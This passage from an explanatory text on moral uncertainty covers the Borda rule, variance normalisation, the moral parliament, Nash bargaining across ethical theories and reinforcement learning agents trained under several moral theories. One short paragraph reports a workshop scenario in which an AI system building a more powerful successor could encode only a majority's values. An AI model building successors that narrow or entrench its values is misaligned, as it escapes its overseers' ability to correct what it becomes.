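|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

B is close to the best option on both theories and has the highest raw average, 8.6 against 6 for A and 4 for C. But the two theories rank the options in exactly opposite orders, so under the Borda rule A scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4, B scores 0 and C scores −0.4. A wins because theory 1 has more credence, and B gets no credit for being a good compromise. The Borda rule uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options, so the book recommends it only for theories that provide nothing more than a ranking.

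Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the rule misrepresents even those theories, because it turns their ranks into numbers. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 put the middle option exactly halfway between the others, but a ranking shows only that it lies somewhere between them.

He also objects that the result depends on how one counts options. In the book's trolley case, Sophie can do nothing, pull a switch or push a large man onto the track. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 30 per cent in each of two Kantian theories, and under the Borda rule she should pull the switch. But if she can pull it left or right with the same effect, and counts these as two options, she should do nothing. MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option splits its size. Tarsney doubts that anyone can define these sizes in a natural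 way without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation.

His alternative, the McKelvey uncovered set, compares options in pairs. Roughly, it eliminates an option only if some rival beats it and does at least as well against every other option. He claims that this method mostly avoids the objection about changing credences, though several options can remain.

### Equalising the spread

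If moral theories measure how much better one option is than another but share no common unit, one can rescale them before averaging. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. The book shows a problem with applying this rule to all conceivable options. In its example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst case is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which every wrong act is about equally bad. Lockhart's rule makes the lie about as bad under the absolutist theory as the agony is under utilitarianism, so she must tell the truth.

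Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argued in 2020 for equalising the variance instead. Variance normalisation takes three steps:

1. Subtract a theory's average score from each of its scores.
2. Divide the results by the theory's standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance.
3. Multiply by the credence in the theory and add up across theories.

Theory 1 has an average of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 4.50, so A, B and C get 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41. Theory 2 has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.32, so they get −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93. The results of all three methods are below, with the winning score in bold.

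| | Raw average | Raw average, theory 2 × 100 | Borda | Variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | **0.4** | −0.07 |
| B | **8.6** | 325.4 | 0 | **0.54** |
| C | 4 | **400** | −0.4 | −0.47 |

Multiplying theory 2's scores by 100 changes the winner by raw average from B to C, much as rescaling one theory changed what Kira should eat. Any multiplier above 6.75 has the same effect, and any below about 0.19 makes A the winner. The Borda and variance scores do not change, because rescaling preserves the ranking and the relative distances.

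The book gives two arguments for choosing variance over other measures of spread. Both rest on proportional say, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on one's credence in it and not on its units. The first argument treats each theory's scores as a point in space. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence, and any other theory's distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal variance means equal influence. The second argument assumes complete ignorance about how a person's credence is divided. A small increase in her credence in a theory should then improve the expected result, by that theory's own measure, by the same amount whichever theory it is, and this happens only if the theories are given equal variance.

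Proportional say distorts comparisons between theories whose stakes really differ. Suppose a hundred humans are worth 100 both to a utilitarian who counts only humans and to one who also counts animals, and adding 800 animals raises the total to 500 for the second. Rescaling the theories to the same range cuts the value of the hundred humans to 20 on the second theory, although the two utilitarians never disagreed about humans. Equalising the variance would distort the comparison in a similar way. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve variance normalisation for theories that have no true common unit, and do not offer it as a way to discover one.

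Even within those limits, variance normalisation is much less useful when few options are available. If C is removed from the example, every theory that prefers one of the two remaining options gives it a normalised score of 1 and the other −1. A then wins by 60 per cent to 40, although it is only one point ahead on theory 1 and eight points behind on theory 2. In any choice between two options, variance normalisation gives the same answer as choosing whatever is most likely to be right, a rule the book rejected because it ignores how wrong an option might be. Including C also changes the choice between A and B, even though C itself is not chosen. Newberry and Ord list such conflicts with the principles of decision theory among the drawbacks of normalisation.

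One could avoid both results by normalising over all conceivable options. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to use only the available ones, though they say they are not confident, because nobody could work out the variance of a theory over everything anyone might ever do. (Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman later adapted the method to machines that choose sequences of actions.)

They also argue that restricting the calculation to the available options gives a principled answer to infectious incomparability. That is plausible when a theory's only incomparability is between options that are not available, since we can still score the ones that are. It is less clear what to do when the available options are themselves incomparable. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and treats C as incomparable with both. By simple counting, the Borda scores are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. These scores place C between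 A and B, even though the theory does not rank C against either.

### Combining theories of different kinds

A person may have some credence in a theory that scores every act, some in one that only ranks acts, and some in one that only lists prohibitions. Tarsney argues in *Vive la Différence?* that philosophers have understated this variety. An extreme libertarian theory might only sort acts into those that violate someone's rights and those that do not. Other theories distinguish between sizes of infinity, or use a second value only to break ties on the first. Common-sense morality seems to mix several structures. It gives exact comparisons when a medicine could help two people or five, but only rough ones between works of art, perhaps including what Ruth Chang calls "parity". It also treats punishing an innocent person as more than just a large amount of ordinary harm.

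Tarsney says a rule covers a theory if the rule can use the theory's assessments and its result depends on the information in them. MEC does not cover a theory that only ranks options, and choosing the option most likely to be permissible does not fully cover one that scores them. Since most plausible rules cover only some theories, Tarsney considers adding structure to the simpler theories, removing it from the richer ones, or combining similar theories first and then combining the results. He finds serious drawbacks in all three but tentatively defends the third as the least bad.

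MacAskill and colleagues reject it because of the following case, in which theories 2 and 3 share a unit:

| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (ranking only) | 4/9 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Theory 2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Averaging theories 2 and 3 gives a slight preference for C, which has their combined credence of 5/9 and so outweighs the ranking. If the person then gives up theory 2 altogether, her credences become 4/7 in theory 1 and 3/7 in theory 3, and A wins. A therefore wins because she lost confidence in a theory that put it first.

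The book's alternative is to combine everything in one step. This method gives the rankings Borda scores, adjusts for variance so that these scores and those of the scored theories vary equally, and takes a single weighted average. It treats theories with a common unit as one block to preserve their relative stakes. In this example, A then wins both before and after the change.

Tarsney pointed out to them privately that the fault returns when there is also uncertainty about facts. Suppose theory 1 scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and has no common unit with its rival. The rival gives the same scores if some factual hypothesis is true and the reverse if it is false. The person has a credence of 2/9 that the rival is correct and the hypothesis true, and 3/9 that the rival is correct and the hypothesis false. The rival's expected scores are then 8, 10 and 12. Normalisation makes this small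 preference for C as large as theory 1's preference for A, and C wins. If the person then becomes certain that the hypothesis is false, A wins, even though the rival favoured A only if the hypothesis was true.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that one should weigh every combination of theory and fact in the same step. They concede that this overrides any theory with its own view of risk, such as one that tells people to avoid the worst possible outcome, because the method would keep the theory's scores for outcomes but discard its advice about risk. They endorse the one-step method very tentatively.

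### Writing down an absolute prohibition

MEC and variance normalisation need a number for each option. The voting methods need only a ranking, though the Borda rule converts the ranking into numbers. A deontologist who holds that lying is absolutely forbidden could represent this view in several ways.

| How to write a ban on lying | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| A large negative number | Lying is very bad | The absoluteness, since enough lives would outweigh the lie |
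| Minus infinity | No finite benefit justifies a lie | Any difference between one lie and ten, or between a small risk of lying and a certain lie |
| Two numbers, one for lies and one for welfare, with lies always compared first | The priority of the ban, and the difference between one lie and ten | Any influence for rival theories over choices that involve lying |
| Last place in a ranking | Lying is the worst option available | How much worse it is, and the absoluteness, since other theories can outvote the ban |

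The pair of numbers comes closest to what an absolutist believes, but averaging every theory in this form brings back fanaticism. Any credence in the ban, however small, affects the first number, so the second is never considered.

Variance normalisation handles Kira's dinner differently again. Her no-pork theory scored the pork pie at −50 and the other dishes at 0. Normalising turns these scores into −1.41 and 0.71, and would do the same if the first figure were −5 or −5 million. Nobody has to invent a number for how wrong eating pork is any more, which removes one of the worst features of the original table, but the ban now has a fixed, moderate weight. If Kira treats her four theories as having no common unit and normalises them all, linguine wins with 0.30, against −0.01 for the curry and −0.29 for the pie. Her human-welfare theory favoured tastier food by only a point or two on the shared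 scale, but that preference now counts for about as much as an objection to killing a pig.

The Borda rule also preserves only part of Kant's ranking, in which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help. If all three are options in one choice, the rule keeps their order. But murder scores −1 when the only alternative is harmless, and so does lying. The scores therefore don't show that murder is worse than lying when the two appear in separate decisions.

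Many deontologists also hold that some good acts go beyond duty. This conflicts with the book's rule that an option is permissible only if no other option is more choiceworthy. Under that rule, if giving away half one's income is more choiceworthy than giving a tenth, giving a tenth is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues answer that most accounts explain such acts by something other than choiceworthiness, such as the praise they deserve. On one remaining account, both acts are permissible but there is more reason to do the generous one. They find this account implausible, and suggest that anyone who holds it should score the generous act higher and may need a separate theory of what is permissible under uncertainty.

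A deontologist could do without distances between levels of wrongness, and so would not have to decide how many mild wrongs make a grave one. Tarsney and Ron Aboodi have each defended a condition called stochastic dominance for theories that only rank options but whose levels one can compare. Suppose the levels are "gravely wrong", "mildly wrong" and "permissible". If one option has a 10 per cent chance of being gravely wrong and a 30 per cent chance of being wrong at all, while another has chances of 20 and 40 per cent, the first is safer at every level, so one should prefer it.

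MacAskill and colleagues call the approach promising but far from a complete theory. It requires judging that a grave wrong on one theory is worse than a mild wrong on another, which a sceptic about such comparisons might refuse to do. It also leaves many choices open. For example, neither option dominates if one has a 10 per cent chance of being gravely wrong, the other has a 30 per cent chance of being mildly wrong, and both are otherwise permissible.

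## The moral parliament

Averaging and the Borda rule turn moral theories into numbers and combine the numbers with a fixed formula. In 2006 Nick Bostrom suggested a different procedure, which he developed with Toby Ord. A person imagines delegates for each theory meeting to bargain and vote, then does what they decide. Bostrom (2009) described the idea informally in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, and called it a metaphor that he and Ord did not think "literally and exactly correct".

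Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism would have 90 egoists and 10 utilitarians. The utilitarians are too few to win most votes, but they can trade their support on matters they care little about for concessions on those they care about most. Bostrom supposed that this person might give part of her income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction, and otherwise live selfishly.

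He left most of the rules open. In a comment, he added that delegates should not blackmail one another, though he had no full account of what this ruled out. He also said there that he had not defined how the parliament's agenda is set.

In 2014, users of the online forum LessWrong tried to fill these gaps in a thread called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. In a Polymath project, mathematicians work on a problem in public, one small comment at a time. One participant worked through a simple trade in which a person has credence 2/3 in theory 1 and 1/3 in theory 2. She will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability, and the delegates negotiate before they know which choice she will face.

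| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (2/3) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory 2 (1/3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If they fail to agree, a lottery weighted by credence settles either choice, giving theory 1 an expected score of 1 and theory 2 an expected score of 0.5. If they instead agree that the person will always choose A over B and choose D over C three times out of four, the expected scores rise to 1.125 and 0.75. Both delegations gain because each concedes where it has less at stake by its own measure, and nobody has to compare a unit of theory 1 with a unit of theory 2.

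Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worried that a delegate might threaten to vote against something vital unless the others made concessions to her. He wanted a form of negotiation that would lead to the right answer. Another participant replied that anyone who could define the right answer precisely enough to test for it would already have solved the problem.

A participant in two workshops in Boston reported a related difficulty called ensemble stability. In the imagined scenario, an AI system that took its values from a kind of parliament was building a more powerful successor. A majority of delegates could vote for a successor that represented only their own theories. Workshop participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this.

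### A lottery that never takes place

Newberry and Ord gave the fullest account of the procedure in 2021. It has four steps:

1. Each theory receives delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it.
2. The delegates negotiate. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion, in the belief that a lottery weighted by votes will pick the winner. An option with 30 per cent of the votes would have a 30 per cent chance.
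4. The option with the most votes wins, and no lottery takes place.

The pretence protects minorities. If the delegates knew that the largest vote would win, 51 out of 100 could ignore the other 49. Under a lottery, even five delegates have a 5 per cent chance of getting an option that the other 95 dread, so the 95 have a reason to offer them something better. But a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supported. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates believe in the lottery, which preserves the incentive to bargain, while the option with the most votes actually wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but it can work here because the delegates are imaginary and know only what the person imagining them decides.

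In Kira's case, they expect the delegates to settle on the lentil curry because none of them strongly objects to it.

A reader of Bostrom's original post objected that the pretence can also backfire, and the LessWrong thread took up the objection. Suppose 30 delegates favour option X. The other 70 think X gravely wrong, but they are split 25, 25 and 20 between three alternatives they consider almost equally good. If they believe in the lottery, they have little reason to unite behind one alternative, since X has a 30 per cent chance however they divide their votes. They each vote for their favourite, and X wins with 30 votes.

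Participants in the thread suggested approval voting, in which delegates can vote for several options, or a series of elimination rounds. With elimination rounds, the delegates would have to forget each round before the next to keep believing in the lottery. Either change might work, but the procedure Newberry and Ord recommend includes neither.

### The argument from compromise

Newberry and Ord's most distinctive argument for the parliament is that it can find compromises that MEC misses. They describe a choice between two options, each excellent according to one theory and "barely conscionable" according to the other. Many people would think a third option the appropriate choice if it were fairly good according to both. The scores below illustrate the argument for someone with equal credence in the two theories.

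| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

MEC does not select C under any weighting of the two theories. The weights reflect both credence and the rate of exchange between the two scales. If theory 1 has weight w and theory 2 has weight 1 − w, then A scores 1 + 9w, B scores 10 − 9w, and C always scores 5. A and B tie at 5.5 when w is one half, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 5.5.

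The last column shows a simple form of the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option with the highest product of the parties' gains over a baseline, here a score of 0 for each theory. C wins easily because a low score on any one theory keeps an option's product small. If we raise each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, C still wins for any credence in theory 1 between about 30 and 70 per cent.

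But the person could flip a coin between A and B. The coin flip has an expected score of 5.5 under each theory, which is higher than C's, and the product of its scores is 30.25. The case for C therefore depends on excluding lotteries.

This exclusion is awkward for Newberry and Ord, because their delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote. If half of them vote for A and half for B, both sides expect 5.5, so neither has a reason to accept C. Someone might still prefer C because it is certain to be tolerable, whereas the lottery will produce an outcome that one theory or the other finds barely conscionable. But if the scores reflect how each theory ranks gambles, both theories rank the lottery above C, and that person is more cautious than either theory requires.

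The argument is stronger for compromises that beat the coin flip. If C scores 6 on both theories, MEC now selects it, but only when w is between about 44 and 56 per cent. The Nash rule without lotteries selects C when w is between about 22 and 78 per cent. If lotteries are allowed, the range for C alone shrinks to 44 to 56 per cent. As w rises further, the Nash rule selects a lottery between C and A, with a growing chance of A, and it selects A outright only above about 93 per cent. MEC switches from C to A all at once, so the Nash rule gives more weight to compromise, though often through a lottery.

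Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give a more natural example. Jane is giving away her savings and finds total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong, equally plausible. She could fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births, or a contraception programme that prevents two pregnancies. If she splits the money, the two gifts cancel out. On both theories, funding malaria nets is better than doing nothing, so representatives of the two theories would do well to agree on nets. A coin flip is no improvement, since the possible gain and loss are equally large on either theory. But nets would also be the best choice under MEC if the stakes were equal on the two theories, so the example supports compromise more than it supports a parliament.

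### The parliament as a bargaining problem

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set voting aside and applied the Nash solution directly. They treat each theory as a party to a negotiation and select the option x, which may be a lottery, with the highest value of:

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here p₁ is the credence in theory 1, u₁(x) is option x's score under that theory, and d₁ is the theory's score if negotiations fail. The scores d₁ to dₙ make up the disagreement point, and an option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory.

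Two of the parliament's claimed advantages follow from the formula. First, it needs no common unit. Multiplying all of theory 1's scores by 100 increases every product by the same factor, so the winner does not change. Second, the result doesn't depend on how one counts identical versions of a theory. If a person divides a 90 per cent credence equally among ten copies of utilitarianism, their ten factors, each raised to the power 0.09, multiply to the original factor raised to the power 0.9.

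The formula also needs a disagreement point, and it is unclear what to use. When a wage negotiation fails, the workers may strike, but nothing in particular happens when moral theories fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available score on each theory, a lottery between the options ranked highest by each theory, weighted by credence, or some outside standard such as doing nothing.

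Their example of Abdullah shows that the choice matters. He must award a grant but is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do.

| | All sentient creatures | Only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

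Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories and uses the worst available scores as the disagreement point. Without the rat proposal, that point is (10, 0). The product of the gains over it is 5 × 9 = 45 for eradicating the disease and 0 for the other two options, so he should choose the disease project. With the rat proposal, the disagreement point falls to (−50, 0). The product is now 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project, so he should choose cash transfers instead, even though he would never fund the rat proposal that changed the result.

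Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by ignoring any option if an alternative is better on one theory and no worse on the others. They add that variance normalisation has the same problem and can avoid it in the same way.

The model handles stakes less well. Suppose there are two options, each the favourite of one theory, and the disagreement point is set at the worst scores. If the first option has probability q and the credence in the theory that favours it is p, the product is proportional to q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p), which is highest when q = p. The solution is therefore a lottery that gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves applies this to someone who is 90 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10 per cent confident that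 it is seriously wrong. On this model, she should eat meat with 90 per cent probability, however serious the possible wrong is, whereas under MEC she should probably refrain.

The same difficulty had come up in the LessWrong thread, in the case of someone on her deathbed with one important decision left. Her delegates cannot trade concessions because there is nothing else to vote on. One participant suggested adding dummy motions without telling the delegates they were fake, and admitted that this was "quite ugly".

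Stakes begin to matter when the delegates can consider several issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a fixed sum to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. In each pair below, the utilitarian score comes first.

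| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The utilitarian cares much more about where the money goes, and the defender of common-sense morality about the killing. If they negotiate over both issues at once, each gets her way on the issue that matters more to her, and the result scores 9 on each theory. But if Jenny treats the issues as two separate decisions, she should flip a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score on each theory is 0. The model gives much worse advice when she divides her choices finely, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to decide how finely to divide them.

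They also doubt whether its preference for compromise is the right kind. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Because a logarithm rises more slowly as the gain increases, a loss to a theory close to its disagreement point counts for more than an equal gain to one far above it. The model is therefore cautious about moral uncertainty but not about uncertainty over facts.

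Their example is James, who is dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. Many people in his position are strongly inclined to split the money. MEC supports splitting only if each extra pound does less good than the one before. The Nash model can support it even when every pound does the same amount of good, but it then gives equal support to a lottery that sends the whole budget to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to flip a weighted coin. If they are right, the model supports splitting for a reason that few people who favour splitting would accept.

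The bargaining model is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC. With two options and the worst scores as the disagreement point, the favourite of a theory with 1 per cent credence is chosen with only 1 per cent probability. Other disagreement points make the model less resistant. Suppose the two options are one unit apart on both theories, and failed negotiations would be 200 units worse than the less favoured option for the theory with 99 per cent credence, but only a hundredth of a unit worse for its rival. The favourite of the 1 per cent theory is then chosen with certainty, because a breakdown would be so much worse for the more credible theory that its bargaining position is very weak.

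The model doesn't handle theories with an unusual structure any better than MEC does, either. It needs scores that reflect how a theory ranks gambles, so it cannot use a theory whose rankings are circular. Greaves also notes that it recommends almost nothing if a person has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. No option brings a gain on that theory, so every product includes a factor of 0 and is therefore 0. Leaving such a theory out looks arbitrary, because the units don't matter, and so a theory on which the outcomes differ very slightly would still have its full bargaining weight.

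In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was worse than at least one version of MEC, but in their 2024 journal version they called it an open question which was better. The parliament's advantages over MEC are smaller than they first appear, because a version of MEC that rescales each theory's scores shares many of them.

### Cycles, agendas and constitutions

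Newberry and Ord concede that their parliament can give inconsistent verdicts from one choice to the next. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories that rank three options as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

If only A and B are available, two-thirds of the delegates vote for A. If the options are B and C, two-thirds vote for B, and if they are C and A, two-thirds vote for C. She should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Political theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox. The delegates cannot avoid it by compromising, because each vote has only two options and they have nothing else to trade.

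If the parliament considers each decision separately, it can approve a series of choices that is worse on every theory than some other series, as with Jenny's two coin flips. The delegates also cannot give way on a trivial matter now in return for support on a serious one later. A wider agenda would help, and settling every decision of a person's life in one sitting would remove the problem, but nobody could work out what the delegates would decide in that sitting. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense, and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options fairly clear. This is sensible advice for everyday use, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency.

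They think a cost like this is hard to avoid. Each theory's number of delegates depends only on credence, so no theory gains influence by assigning enormous stakes to every decision. For the same reason, a parliament that considers one decision at a time can't account for the stakes being much higher under one theory than under another.

Newberry and Ord's last concession is that politics offers no agreed constitution for a moral parliament to copy, whereas MEC has expected utility theory as its model. They show how much depends on the rules by describing the rival methods as parliaments too. Following one's favourite theory is like giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is like approval voting without deals, and MEC is like a vote in which delegates score each option and the highest total wins.

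This makes the parliament useful for comparing methods, but it also means that "do what your moral parliament decides" is incomplete advice until someone specifies the rules. Newberry and Ord accept that specifying a parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They still think that people may find a parliament easier to use than a calculation of expected choiceworthiness. That may be true of someone considering three or four theories, but she has to guess how the bargaining would go, and she may well guess that it would end in the choice she already preferred.

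### What the delegates represent

Newberry and Ord call their proposal optimistic because it assumes that dialogue between theories is possible. The dialogue is limited to offers. A Kantian delegate can promise her vote in exchange for another delegate's, but she can't persuade anyone that lying is wrong, because each delegate's preferences are fixed.

Some participants in the LessWrong thread wanted to relax this, and one suggested that delegates might trade small changes in their preferences instead of votes. Another replied that persuasion would complicate the model without improving it, because the difficult moral reasoning should happen within each theory. There is a good case for this division of labour, since the person already weighed the arguments for and against Kant when deciding how many Kantian delegates to admit. If she hears a better argument, she can change their number without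 the delegates having to argue the matter again.

That answers the complaint about persuasion, but bargaining itself may be contrary to a theory. As one participant observed, a strict deontologist will not lie even to avoid having to tell ten lies later. A delegate who accepts one lie today in return for honesty in ten later votes is trying to minimise the number of lies, which is a different moral view. The thread contains two ways to avoid this, and both have odd results:

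- **Score whole courses of action.** The delegate scores a plan at 1 if it contains no violation and 0 otherwise. She then has no reason to prefer one lie to ten, so once some violation is unavoidable she has nothing left to bargain for.
- **Refuse all deals.** The delegate always votes for the one right option. Under majority voting, she and her colleagues dictate every decision if they hold more than half the seats, and with fewer seats they have no means of winning concessions.

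Newberry and Ord also allow delegates to propose new options during negotiations, and a list of preferences seems insufficient for that. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a trolley that will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man called George in front of it. A delegate might propose dangling only George's legs over the track, so that he survives and the trolley stops after killing one of the strangers. This looks like a compromise in terms of lives and injuries, but a defender of George's rights would reject it because it still violates his right against bodily harm and uses him merely as a means.

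A delegate could give the new proposal, dangling George's legs, a suitably low score only if she, or the person imagining her, understood why pushing him was wrong. She could not work out that score from her existing scores for pushing him and for leaving him alone.

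## Training reinforcement learning agents under moral uncertainty

Anyone consulting an imaginary parliament has to guess how the delegates would vote, but a programmer can run the vote if she can write each moral theory in a form a machine can use. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* for software agents facing versions of the trolley problem. Kyle Bogosian had discussed moral uncertainty in machines four years earlier, but without algorithms or experiments.

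In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action a in state s and arrives in a new state s′, and a reward function assigns a number to that move. Over many attempts the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more total reward. A programmer who was certain of utilitarianism could write a reward function that counts harm and train the agent on it.

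### One reward function for each theory

Ecoffet and Lehman give up the single reward function. Each theory i has its own choiceworthiness function Wᵢ(s, a, s′), which scores every move, and a credence Cᵢ, which the designer takes from her own beliefs or from a survey. For each theory the agent also learns a value function:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ Wᵢ(s, a, s₁) + γᵢ Wᵢ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γᵢ² Wᵢ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

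This is the total score the agent can expect under theory i if it starts with action a in state s. The discount factor γᵢ, between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. Different theories might call for different discount factors, but the experiments are short and use 1 throughout. The later actions a₁, a₂ and so on come from the agent's actual policy, which is a compromise between the theories. The utilitarian value of an action therefore depends on what the agent will do next, not on what a utilitarian would do.

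The obvious way to combine the theories is to add up their scores, weighted by credence, and train on the result as an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = C₁ × W₁(s, a, s′) + C₂ × W₂(s, a, s′) + …

This is MEC applied step by step, and it inherits the difficulty about units. In the classic trolley problem, X people are on the main track and one is on the side track:

| | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
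|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

With equal credences, the weighted reward favours flipping the switch when X is more than 2. If the programmer multiplies the deontological scores by ten, X has to be more than 11, although that theory's preferences have not changed. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use the weighted sum only to merge theories that share a scale, and combine the rest by voting.

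### Nash voting

Their first method interprets proportional say as equal spending power. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, every theory gets the same voting budget.
2. At each step, a separate voting agent for each theory casts a vote on every available action. Votes can be any size, and negative votes count against an action.
3. The program multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and carries out the action with the highest total.
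4. Each theory pays for its votes according to their size. If a voting agent overspends, the program shrinks its votes to fit the remaining budget, and it has nothing left for the rest of the episode.

In slides for a talk also called *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Lehman and Ecoffet work through one round of voting between two theories. Theory 1 has 20 per cent credence and a remaining budget of 3.5. It votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, which uses 3 of its budget. Theory 2 has 80 per cent credence and a remaining budget of 2.1. It votes −0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for switching, which uses 1.5. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent flips the switch. The theories enter the next round with budgets of 0.5 and 0.6.

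Each voting agent is a small neural network that learns to collect as much choiceworthiness as it can for its own theory while the others do the same. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no voting agent could do better by changing only its own votes. Such an equilibrium can be bad for every agent, unlike the Nash bargaining solution in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, which picks an outcome that is good for all parties taken together.

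The order of operations in step 3 matters because of the old problem that splitting one theory into several versions can change the result. Suppose the program multiplied the budgets by credence instead of the votes, and deducted the square of each vote from the budget. In a single decision, utilitarianism with 60 per cent credence could cast a vote of √0.6, or about 0.77, and deontology with 40 per cent could cast √0.4, or about 0.63. If the designer then split deontology into two versions with 20 per cent each, their votes would add up to 2 × √0.2, or about 0.89, and the decision would be reversed even though the total credence in deontology had not changed. Multiplying the votes by credence avoids this.

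### Variance voting

A voting agent that slightly prefers one action may put its whole budget on it, just as a voter may exaggerate. Officials at a real election cannot stop this because they cannot see what voters really want. A programmer can, since she has each theory's value function. In the second method, variance voting, Ecoffet and Lehman take away the theories' freedom to choose their votes and compute the votes directly:

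Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ(s) is theory i's average value over the actions available in state s. To find σᵢ, one calculates the variance of the theory's values across the actions in each state, averages those variances over all the states the agent visits, and takes the square root. The agent then picks the action with the highest sum of Cᵢ × Vᵢ(s, a) across theories.

Variance normalisation for single choices ignored the stakes whenever there were only two options. Averaging over states fixes this. In another example from the slides, theory 1 gives two actions values of 1 and −2. With a σ of 2, its votes are 0.75 and −0.75. Theory 2 gives them values of 0 and 1. With a σ of 1, its votes are −0.5 and 0.5. Both theories have less at stake here than they usually do, so their votes are weaker than usual.

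Ecoffet and Lehman also derive the formula from Nash voting. If each theory must cast votes that are a rescaled copy of its values, pays the square of each vote, and spends its entire budget, it divides its values by exactly this σ. The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed in advance. This is a strong assumption for an agent whose actions determine which states it visits, so the proof makes the formula attractive but doesn't show that proportional say requires it.

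The value functions need some care as well. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates its estimate on the assumption that it will take the best next action. That is too optimistic for a theory that may be outvoted at the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman instead move each estimate towards this target:

yᵢ = Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the new state, including an occasional random one during training. Learning from the action actually taken goes by the name SARSA, so they call the algorithm Variance-SARSA.

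This matters in one of their trolley problems, where the agent has to lie to a guard protecting a large man before it can push the man in front of the trolley.

| | Lie to the guard | Push the man | Let the trolley hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0 | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −0.5 | −4 | 0 |

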